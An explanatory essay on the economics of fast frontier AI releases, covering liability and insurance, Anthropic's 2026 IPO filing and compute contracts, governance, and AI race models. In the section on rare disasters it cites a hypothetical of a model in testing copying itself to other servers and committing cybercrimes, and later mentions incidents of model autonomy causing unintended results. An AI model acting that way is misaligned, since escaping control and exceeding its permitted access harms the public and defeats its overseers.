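# Why AI developers release quickly, and which of the resulting risks cannot be insured

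## How harm from an AI product becomes a cost to its maker

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They sell access to these models, and releasing one early can win customers and investors ahead of rivals. A released model can also hurt people, including people who never chose to use it. How much of that harm the developer pays for depends mostly on liability law and insurance. Liability law lets an injured person claim money from whoever caused the injury. A company that might face such claims can buy insurance, which means it pays an insurer a regular fee and the insurer pays some or all of the claims.

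Lawsuits over AI products have already led to large awards and settlements. According to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026), a Florida jury in 2025 found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driving software and awarded the victims more than $240 million. That year, Anthropic also agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit over the text it used to train its models.

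### From a faulty model to a lawsuit

A hypothetical case shows the usual route from harm to cost. A developer releases a new model, and a company that manages heating for apartment buildings uses it to build a boiler controller. The controller treats a pressure alarm as a sensor fault and ignores it. The boiler bursts, wrecking the bakery next door and injuring the baker, who has never bought anything from either company.

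Third-party harm is harm to someone who is neither the company nor its customer. (Insurers use the term more loosely. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, includes harm to a firm's own customers in third-party liability.) AI products seem likely to cause a good deal of such harm. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the example of software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend before trial. If the software is biased, it harms defendants, who did not buy it.

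The baker can sue the developer as well as the heating company, even though she has no contract with the developer. According to an analysis in Lawfare, an online legal publication, a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk. What the baker has to prove depends on which of two rules the court applies.

Under negligence law, a defendant pays for harm only if it took inadequate care. According to a separate Lawfare article, the person suing must show it is probable that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to meet it, and injured her as a result.

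Under strict liability, a person or company must pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. The legal economist Shavell (2008) writes in *Liability for Accidents* that courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

Negligence is the normal rule, so the baker would probably have to show what the developer should have done differently, such as testing how the model handles alarms. Under strict liability she would not have to show this, but the developer would keep some defences. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a version of strict liability for frontier developers in which a company could still argue that the claimant had wrongfully caused the damage or failed to limit it.

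The developer and the heating company do have a contract, and it affects who ends up paying. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cap each side's liability to the other at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and exclude lost profits. Anthropic promises to defend a business customer against outsiders' lawsuits only if they concern intellectual property, such as copyright. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 sets the same 12-month cap, with an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. It also requires a business to reimburse OpenAI, without a cap, for outsiders' claims related to any application the business has built. Under OpenAI's terms, a heating company that had paid $60,000 in fees could normally recover at most $60,000 from the developer for its own losses, while the developer could ask it to cover the baker's entire claim. Anthropic's customers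 must cover only claims about data they supplied or about uses that broke its rules.

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that even large companies accept such terms, because only a handful of developers sell frontier models and the alternative is to do without. The baker signed no contract, so she can still collect from the developer. The contract then determines whether the developer is entitled to recover the money from the heating company, which may not have it.

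### Why a developer that does not pay takes too little care

Economists use a simple model, set out by Shavell, to describe the choice of how careful to be. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm an accident would do. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)h*. The table below uses invented figures for a developer choosing how much to test before release, when an accident would do $8 million of harm.

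| Testing | Cost of testing | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to everyone | Developer's cost if it pays a quarter of the harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | 10% | $800,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Some | $200,000 | 4% | $320,000 | $520,000 | $280,000 |
| Extensive | $400,000 | 3% | $240,000 | $640,000 | $460,000 |

Making a developer liable for part of the harm its product causes may not change how much it tests. In this example, some testing is best for everyone taken together. It costs $200,000 and prevents $480,000 of expected harm, while extensive testing costs another $200,000 and prevents only $80,000 more. A developer that pays for none of the harm has no financial reason to test. Neither does one that expects to pay a quarter of it, because testing would save it only $120,000 in expected damages. The developer starts testing only once it expects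 to bear about 42 percent of the harm.

Either liability rule corrects this if courts work well. Under strict liability, the developer's own cost equals the total cost to everyone, so it picks the row with the lowest total cost. Under negligence, if the court sets some testing as the required standard, the developer will test, because meeting the standard costs $200,000 and leaves it owing nothing, while skipping testing exposes it to $800,000 in expected damages. Real courts misjudge how careful a company was, or how careful it should have been, and Shavell notes that such mistakes can lead companies to take too much care as well as too little.

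Negligence and strict liability differ in how often they lead a company to do the risky thing. A developer that has met the negligence standard does not pay for the $320,000 of expected harm that remains after testing. Suppose a release would earn $400,000 before these costs. Under negligence, the developer releases because it pays only the $200,000 cost of testing. Strict liability adds the remaining harm, bringing the total to $520,000, so the developer does not release, which is better for society. Shavell explains that courts judge negligence by the care a company took and rarely by whether it should have engaged in the activity, because they would struggle to weigh the benefits. The timing of an AI release does not fit clearly into either category. Another six months of testing could be called a form of care, but a court would have trouble deciding how many months were enough.

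Customers have a lever that the baker lacks. If buyers knew exactly how risky each model was, they would pay less for the riskier ones, and developers would have a reason to be careful even without any law. Buyers of AI models do not know this, so liability still has work to do for them. It has more to do for strangers, who have no purchase to withhold. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reaches the same conclusion from a review of the economic literature: liability matters less for accidents that hurt customers, because market pressure does part of the job. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, which is worth knowing when he argues for more insurance. His point about customers does not depend on that argument.)

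### What the insurer takes on

Suppose the court orders the developer to pay the baker $8 million. The developer's liability policy has a deductible of $500,000, the amount the developer must pay first on any claim. The policy limit, the most the insurer will pay above the deductible, is $5 million. The developer pays the first $500,000, the insurer pays the next $5 million, and the developer pays the remaining $2.5 million. The baker's injury has cost the developer $3 million, and its insurer will probably charge more next year.

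The insurer can make this promise because it makes similar ones to many companies. Suppose each of 1,000 businesses has a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a given year, a loss that could ruin it. An insurer that covers all 1,000 can expect about ten losses a year and will almost never see more than twenty. It can charge each business a premium of, say, $13,000, which covers the average loss of $10,000 and leaves something for expenses, profit and bad years. This is called pooling, and it works only while the losses are roughly independent. CSIS warns that they may not be when thousands of businesses run on the same model.

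Insurers also limit coverage for particular types of loss. An exclusion removes a type of loss from the policy, and a sublimit caps the payout for it below the policy's overall limit. The Stack's *You've put AI everywhere but can you insure against AI going wrong?*, drawing on reporting by the Financial Times, describes a $5 million policy for professional errors that might pay only $25,000 for AI problems. If the developer's policy had the same sublimit, the developer would have to pay $7,975,000 of the baker's $8 million itself.

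Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance. The developer's insurer might cover the first $1 million of losses under a $5 million policy and pay a reinsurer to cover the rest. The amount of cover available for a given risk, which the industry calls capacity, therefore depends partly on what a fairly small number of reinsurers will accept.

A company insured against a loss has less reason to prevent it, a problem known as moral hazard. How serious this is depends on what the insurer can observe. Suppose the developer in the table buys full cover at a premium equal to the expected harm. If the insurer can see how much testing the developer does, it will charge $800,000 without testing and $320,000 with some. Testing then costs the developer $200,000 and saves it $480,000 in premium, so it has the same incentive to test as it would without insurance. If the insurer cannot see the testing,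 it has to charge the same premium either way, and the developer saves nothing by testing.

Trout writes that insurers can reduce moral hazard through deductibles, inspections, safety conditions in the policy and the refusal of claims from policyholders who broke those conditions. He also points out that moral hazard grows with the policy limit. A low limit can therefore have some benefit for safety, because having to pay $2.5 million above its limit gives the developer a reason to be careful next time, provided it has the money to pay.

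Shavell argues that, in the basic model, insurance does not do more harm than good, even if it weakens a company's reason to be careful. Policyholders are better off, since they chose to buy the cover, and victims lose nothing, because they receive full compensation whether or not the company is insured. He adds that the argument needs changing when a company cannot pay for all the harm it does, which is a serious qualification for large AI accidents.

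### Three kinds of loss

AI accidents range from trivial to disastrous, and the baker's case falls in the middle. The pressure on a developer to prevent an accident depends on how large it is and who is harmed. Trout classifies accidents by these two factors, and three of the resulting types matter most here.

Small, frequent errors mostly annoy customers. Someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may lose an afternoon or a few hundred dollars. According to CSIS, false information from Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars. Such errors happen often enough for developers to learn from them and for insurers to gather data on them, and customers who encounter too many can leave.

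Customers can also suffer large losses. Trout gives the example of a company that uses another firm's AI coding agent, which introduces a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns. Here the victims did choose the product, and fear of losing such customers gives the developer some reason to take care. But a liability cap of 12 months' fees could leave the customer with most of the loss.

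Rare disasters can also harm outsiders. Trout compares these to a reactor meltdown or a major oil spill, and sets the threshold for a catastrophe at $100 million. In his AI example, a model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Nobody has bought that model, so no customer can punish the developer by leaving, and no contract covers the people harmed. Liability and insurance therefore have to supply nearly all of the financial pressure, but these are the cases where both have the least evidence to draw on. There may be no earlier accident of the same kind from which to estimate the odds.

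Some harms don't fit neatly into one category. Trout classifies a model's reproduction of someone's copyrighted work as a small harm to outsiders, but small harms add up when one company does the same thing to many people. Anthropic's copyright settlement was $1.5 billion, more than many disasters cost.

Suppose, finally, that the faulty boiler controller runs in ten thousand buildings and the boilers fail in the same cold week. The victims would have to trace the failures to the model and, in a negligence claim, show what the developer should have done differently. Their claims might exceed the developer's assets. Its insurer would pay only up to the policy limit, and nothing if the policy excluded AI. A developer choosing between releasing this month and testing for another six months therefore has a financial reason to count only the part of the cost it expects to bear.

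## How investors and spending commitments reward speed

A developer that holds a model back for more testing gives up income in the meantime. How much that hurts depends on what it has promised investors and suppliers. Anthropic made much of this information public in October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company gives the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after an initial public offering (IPO) that raised about $81.3 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

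The pressure to release quickly starts with investors, who pay a price that makes sense only if the company keeps growing fast. To grow, the company signs contracts for computing capacity years before it knows how much customers will want. Most of that cost is fixed, but the revenue that covers it depends on how much customers use each month. If revenue falls short, the company has to raise more money, probably on worse terms.

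### A price that assumes growth

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times its revenue in the first half of 2025. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from an amended filing, that revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17.0 billion in the third. Revenue therefore grew by about 144 percent from the first quarter to the second, and by 47 percent from the second to the third.

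Investors treated growth of 47 percent in three months as a disappointment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his analysis of the S-1 on thezvi that this was not good growth and that prediction markets marked the company down by about 4 percent on the news.

Investors care how fast revenue grows because it affects how long they wait for a return. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* puts the valuation Anthropic was seeking at $1.5 trillion, which is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If investors will pay only ten times annual revenue once growth has settled down (a multiple invented for this example), Anthropic would need revenue of $150 billion a year just to be worth what they paid. It would get there in about six months if revenue grew 47 percent a quarter. At 10 percent a quarter, it would take just over two years, and the investors would have earned nothing in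 the meantime.

New models drive much of the growth. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), Anthropic attributed the year-over-year rise in its third-quarter revenue to model and product releases that expanded usage. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown partly on users disliking several of Anthropic's models and on an impressive rival from OpenAI. Price cuts on new versions and contractual discounts also took about $600 million off the quarter's increase. Outsiders can't separate these causes using the published figures, but on either account, when a developer's models fall behind, its revenue soon suffers.

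### Computing capacity bought in advance

Developers train and run their models on specialised chips in data centres, and they call this capacity compute. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), they often have to commit to buying it before they know what demand will be, so they risk shrinking their margins if they buy too much and turning customers away if they buy too little.

Anthropic at first bought too little compute. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that, according to chief executive Dario Amodei, the company had planned for tenfold annual growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate in early 2026. Customers ran into usage limits, so Anthropic rented an entire data centre from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns a competing AI developer. Later in the year, Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute at short notice, at prices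 well above those in its long-term contracts. That purchase, along with a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

A developer avoids paying those prices by signing contracts earlier and for longer terms. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists the main contracts and their exit terms. The table below gives the five largest, with an updated Google figure from Rijo.

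| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom (chip leases) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, starting in stages from 2026 | Only after a default |
| Google | About $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
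| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract, or for capacity it hasn't delivered |

The Amazon contract averages $11 billion a year for ten years. Anthropic owes the minimum whether or not it uses the capacity, an arrangement known as take-or-pay. Under a similar term in the Google contract, Anthropic pays Google the difference if it spends less than it promised.

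Published totals for all these commitments run from about $450 billion to about $900 billion, mainly because they count different things:

- The Wall Street Journal's figure of around $450 billion, which Mowshowitz quotes, covers cloud computing agreements in a draft of the prospectus.
- Reuters counted at least $518 billion in a September draft, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. This covers six partners, including Broadcom, and puts the SpaceX deal at up to $84.5 billion, before it grew.
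- Fortune's range of $542 billion to $567 billion, summarised in UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, consists of $417 billion in agreements plus $125–150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031.
- Tom's Hardware added up every deal named in the October S-1 and got $782–807 billion. The sum mixes guaranteed minimums with spending ceilings and estimates.
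- Anthropic published its own total on 2 November: $895.4 billion, which it raised to $900.9 billion on 10 November.

Anthropic's own total is the best one to use, though not all of it is firm. According to EconoTimes, about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is in arrangements that Anthropic or its partners can end, or that start only if certain conditions are met. The remaining three-quarters or so has no such terms. The total also excludes deals with no fixed dollar amount, estimated at $150–175 billion.

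When the payments are due matters more than their total. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It owes about $447.5 billion in total by the end of 2030, so payments after those first 12 months average about $116 billion a year, which Anthropic can't cover from sales at their present level.

Anthropic is not about to run out of money, but its contracts would strain its finances later in the decade if growth stalls. Mowshowitz points out that it had spent very little of the capital it had raised, and it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year, though NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* notes that part of this came from the timing of payments.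 Most of the $80.7 billion net loss for the same period is an accounting charge, which arose because the company's rising value made its convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) worth more.

### What a three-month delay costs

Anthropic's customers have committed to far less spending than Anthropic has. In the first nine months of 2026, 79 percent of its revenue came from customers who pay for what they use, according to EconoTimes. NDTV Profit says two customers reportedly supplied about a fifth of first-half revenue. If one of them moves its work to another developer's model, Anthropic loses income but still owes the same amount for computing.

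The SpaceX contract shows how large that bill can be. In May 2026 the price was $1.25 billion a month, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). After several expansions, it is about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December. At that rate, Anthropic would owe $9.3 billion over three months, or about $100 million a day, whether or not it had a new model on sale. The exit clause doesn't help with a three-month delay because, even after the initial periods have ended, a company that gives notice on the first day of the delay is still paying on the last day.

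But $9.3 billion is not what the delay costs, because Anthropic pays it either way. The cost is the income it misses. Suppose the SpaceX machines would earn $12 billion in a quarter with a new model on sale and $8 billion with only older ones. (Both income figures are invented.)

| | Release now | Release three months later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income from the machines over the quarter | $12 billion | $8 billion |
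| Payment to SpaceX | $9.3 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Result for the quarter | $2.7 billion profit | $1.3 billion loss |

The delay costs $4 billion, mostly because Anthropic can't return the machines it isn't using. If it could return a third of them during the delay, it would save $3.1 billion in rent, and the delay would cost only $0.9 billion. Take-or-pay terms can therefore make the same delay several times more expensive.

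The result depends on how much the older models earn. Anthropic says it has consistently had more demand than compute. If so, customers for the older models might fill most of the machines during the delay. If those models brought in $11 billion, the delay would cost $1 billion. If customers left for a rival during the delay and stayed away, the delay would cost more than $4 billion, and the losses would continue after the release.

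The example also assumes that the machines only serve customers. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, and that most of the rest went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. During a delay, Anthropic could use idle machines to train the next model or to test the current one more thoroughly. But new models can also be cheaper to run. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40 percent compared with its predecessor, through a lower price and better efficiency. A company short of compute wants that efficiency as soon as possible.

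The cost of waiting can exceed a developer's share of the harm that testing might prevent. Suppose three more months of testing would cost $4 billion and cut the chance of a $100 billion accident from 6 percent to 1 percent. Waiting would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, so it would be worthwhile for society. But a developer that expects to pay a quarter of the damage would save only $1.25 billion by waiting, so it has a financial reason to release now. If it could hand back the spare machines, waiting would cost it $0.9 billion, and it would have a financial reason to wait even without a change in liability law.

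### Whether shareholders can demand speed

At many listed companies, shareholders who think the managers are too cautious can vote to replace the directors. Anthropic's new shareholders have almost no chance of doing this.

Anthropic's S-1 describes several classes of stock. The public buys Class A shares, with one vote each. The seven founders jointly control a single Class F share, which has no claim on profits but carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Four of the seven can decide an ordinary question, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires one. These holders include Google and Amazon, according to Mowshowitz.

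Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to elect most of the company's board through its own class of stock. The founders' share doesn't give them that power. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic created the trust to help balance its commercial and public aims.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors can cite this duty whether they hold back a profitable model or release it, and the duty includes no rule for when to hold one back.

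The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that public shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run and must trust the founders to do the right thing. This is an advantage if the concern is that investors will force early releases. A more serious worry is whether anyone else would insist on a delay. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which looks to him like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The decision to delay a release therefore rests mostly with the founders.

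### Pressure that needs no vote

Even when a company's founders control every vote, investors can affect it by selling their shares, refusing to buy more, or writing conditions into a loan.

A falling share price affects employees first. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, Anthropic had 1.77 billion stock options outstanding, each a right to buy a share at a set price, and had reserved up to 2.95 billion shares for a new staff equity plan. At a share price of $74, which Mint used for its estimates, a 10 percent fall would cut the value of the shares those options cover by about $13 billion. Employees with much of their wealth in the company therefore have a reason to care about the next quarter's revenue. If the price stays low, Anthropic also has to offer more shares or more cash to keep them.

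The founders' incentives are less clear. Each planned to sell about $250 million of stock in the offering, and Mint reports that a founder can sell or give away 98 percent of his or her holding and still keep a vote in the Class F share. A founder who had done that would control the company but lose little if its share price fell. The company's charitable arm, however, gains when the price rises, because the board can choose to add up to another 2 percent to the charity's holding with each further 50 percent increase. Even people who want the money only for good causes may therefore want the price to rise.

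Lenders can reward revenue growth more directly. Under a deal from March 2026, Anthropic may cover some of its lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom at 9 percent interest. If Anthropic misses revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 percent and the notes can convert into shares at 85 percent of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which summarises reporting by Fortune. The higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest on the full $42 billion. Neither the founders' votes nor the trust can remove these terms without Broadcom's consent.

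Investors get another chance to set terms at the next fundraising. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* quotes the S-1's warning that Anthropic may need more financing "sooner than expected". To raise $50 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the company would have to sell shares worth about 3.3 percent of that value. At a valuation of $1 trillion, it would have to sell 5 percent, so existing owners would give up more of the company for the same money. Managers who expect to raise more capital therefore have a reason to keep growth high until then.

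Some of the suppliers are also investors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing capacity, distribute its models and develop competing ones, and Anthropic told potential shareholders that these companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. A supplier paid by the month has less to lose from a slow release than a shareholder does, so these companies may not all want Anthropic to release at the same speed.

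### How share prices react to releases and failures

None of these channels necessarily rewards speed. If investors thought a rushed release would ruin a developer, its share price would fall when it rushed one, and its staff and lenders would want more testing.

In the best-known case, a February 2023 demonstration of Google's chatbot Bard included a false statement about the James Webb Space Telescope. After Reuters reported the error, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by more than 7 percent in a day, erasing about $100 billion in market value. Investors may have been punishing carelessness, or they may have sold because they feared that Google was falling behind. Many already had that fear, and Microsoft had shown off an AI version of its Bing search engine the day before the shares fell. We can't tell from the price drop alone which explanation is right, but if fear of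 falling behind drove the sale, the lesson for managers was to move faster.

The evidence from 2026 is just as mixed. Investors don't always reward spending. Shares in the computing providers CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by more than 30 percent in October amid worries about debt and the cost of AI expansion, according to NDTV Profit. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of its models' autonomy producing unintended results. The company still raised $81.3 billion in a share sale a few weeks later. The incidents may have lowered the share price, but revenue was growing so fast that the effect went unnoticed.

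Even if investors watched safety closely, share prices would reflect an accident only to the extent that it cost the company money, through damages, lost customers or new regulation. Investors therefore pass on to the company whatever incentive liability law creates, but they can't make up for what the law leaves out. David Hsu of the Wharton School, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, says Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Investing on those terms can be rational if other people would suffer most of the harm.

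### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI has a different structure with a similar purpose. Under a reorganisation it completed in October 2025, its business is also a public benefit corporation, and a nonprofit foundation appoints the board. Investors such as Microsoft own large stakes but don't choose the directors.

OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said it would not happen in 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that OpenAI has moved the listing to 2027. The delay removes some of the pressure from public markets, perhaps only for a year. Until it lists, OpenAI has no daily share price and doesn't have to publish quarterly results, so a single slow quarter is less visible. But it still has to persuade private investors to fund it, and a company preparing to list has an obvious reason to show strong growth first.

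Google and Meta have been public companies for many years, but their founders still control them. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta. The larger difference is that both companies can pay for AI out of advertising profits. If a model arrives three months late, they lose sales and perhaps reputation, but they can still pay their suppliers. Their shareholders also sometimes push for less spending. In April 2024, Meta's shares fell by about 10 percent in a day after Zuckerberg told investors that its AI investments would take years to pay off.

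Google still wants outside money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure, which could make Anthropic's lead short-lived. Google is also due to receive about $121 billion from Anthropic under the contract in the table above, so if Google's own model is late and customers choose Claude instead, some of what they spend goes to Google as rent.

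## Why competition can lower spending on safety

A developer that delays a release loses some income to rivals that do not wait. In most economic models of companies that expect this, competitors take less care than they would if they could agree on a level of care, though in a few they take more. Much depends on whether safety attracts customers or only slows the release.

### A race with one winner

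*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

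A team with a capability of 1.5 that takes every precaution scores 0.5, so it loses to a team with a capability of 0.8 that takes no precautions and scores 0.8. The winner's AI is then certain to cause a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For companies, enmity could represent the profit a firm loses when a rival succeeds first.

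Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. The easiest case to solve is one where nobody knows how capable any team is, their own included. All *n* teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/μ.
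- If it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/*n*.

The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*). If this is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. More teams or more enmity reduce safety. A higher μ increases it, because when capabilities vary widely, cutting a few precautions rarely changes who wins.

The table applies their formulas for the chance of disaster to a race with μ = 2.

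| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

This race is more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capability. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it cuts safety. When every team's capability is public, the leading team only needs to stay ahead of the runner-up, so it cuts safety most when the two are close.

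Adding rivals usually increases the danger too, but not always. If teams know only their own capability and μ is high, only the weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

The finding that too much information makes a race more dangerous depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model and applies it to two states racing for a military technology. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, and cut safety sharply when they learn they are close. Unless a small lead nearly guarantees victory, the first effect is stronger, and the race is safer when both sides know each other's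 capabilities than when each knows only its own. AI customers can switch to a better model that arrives later, so a small lead probably doesn't settle the commercial race. The warning about too much information is therefore the part of the original paper that applies least well to AI companies.

People who fall behind seem to take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competed against an opponent by choosing between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to what the opponent had just done. A game can't reproduce the pressures inside a company, but the pattern fits what Trout expects of AI start-ups. A start-up that falls behind could lose its investors within a year or two, while a rare accident may never happen. He cites studies from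 other industries that found less safe products or more workplace injuries at companies with thin profit margins.

### Two firms that share a market

An example with two AI developers shows what liability law can and can't do about a race between them. They share a market worth 100. If they release at the same speed, each gets 50. If only one rushes, it gets 70 and the other gets 30.

A careful release has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a rushed one has a 2 percent chance. To keep the arithmetic simple, the total chance of a disaster is the sum of the two firms' chances. A disaster at either firm wipes out both firms' earnings, perhaps because the government bans the product.

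If both firms are careful, the chance of disaster is 1 percent, and each expects to earn 50 × 0.99 = 49.5. If only one rushes, the chance is 2.5 percent. That firm expects 70 × 0.975 = 68.25, and the other expects 30 × 0.975 = 29.25. If both rush, the chance is 4 percent, and each expects 50 × 0.96 = 48.

| One firm's expected earnings | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm is careful | 49.5 | 29.25 |
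| Firm rushes | 68.25 | 48 |

A firm earns 18.75 more by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore rush, and each earns 48 instead of the 49.5 it would have earned if neither had rushed.

Nobody in this example has yet paid for harm to outsiders. Suppose a strict liability rule makes each firm pay damages *D* if its own release causes a disaster, and both firms have enough money to pay. (Many would not, which makes the problem worse.) If the rival is careful, being careful pays only when

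49.5 − 0.005*D* > 68.25 − 0.02*D*

0.015*D* > 18.75

*D* > 1,250.

If the rival rushes, the condition is 29.25 − 0.005*D* > 48 − 0.02*D*, which gives the same answer.

Now suppose a disaster would do 1,000 of harm to outsiders, and the courts make the responsible firm pay for all of it. Rushing adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, which raises the firm's expected damages by 15. Both firms still rush, because rushing brings in 18.75. Each expects to keep 48 − 20 = 28 after damages, compared with 44.5 if both had been careful.

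Full liability fails here because the firm that rushes gains at the expense of its rival, whose expected earnings fall by 20.25, from 49.5 to 29.25. Society gains nothing when customers switch firms, since they are buying the same kind of product. The rush causes 15 of extra expected harm to outsiders and lowers the two firms' combined earnings by 1.5. The firm must pay for the 15 of harm but not for the 20.25 its rival loses. In the earlier example, the developer deciding how much to test its boiler software had no rival, so making it pay for all the harm was enough.

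Several details of the example affect this result:

- **How many customers switch.** If rushing won only 66 percent of the market instead of 70, full liability for a harm of 1,000 would just be enough to make both firms careful.
- **Whether speed helps customers.** The example treats an early release as worth no more to buyers than a late one. If one firm's rush gave customers more than 16.5 of extra benefit, beyond what they paid, society would be better off with it.
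- **Which liability rule applies.** Under negligence, a careful firm pays nothing, while a firm that rushes pays for the whole disaster. Care then pays when 0.02*D* > 18.75, or *D* > 937.5, so liability for a harm of 1,000 would work. But the court would have to recognise that a release was rushed.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. Three developers choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Each tends to go too fast because it ignores the danger its research poses to the other two and hopes to win a commercial prize by arriving early.

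In Gan's main scenario, three racing developers face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A rule that sets one pace for all three, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, would lower this to 6 percent. If each developer took into account the full danger of its own research but still competed for the prize, the chance would be 33 percent. If arriving early no longer helped a developer win the prize, but each still ignored the danger to the others, the chance would be 12 percent.

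Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that the developers would spend half their compute on research. These percentages are therefore not forecasts, and the model can't be used to measure how strongly the prize motivates real companies. Its results do suggest that if companies race this fast, the danger they impose on each other is too small to explain why. The developers in the model ignore both losses to outsiders and benefits to customers.

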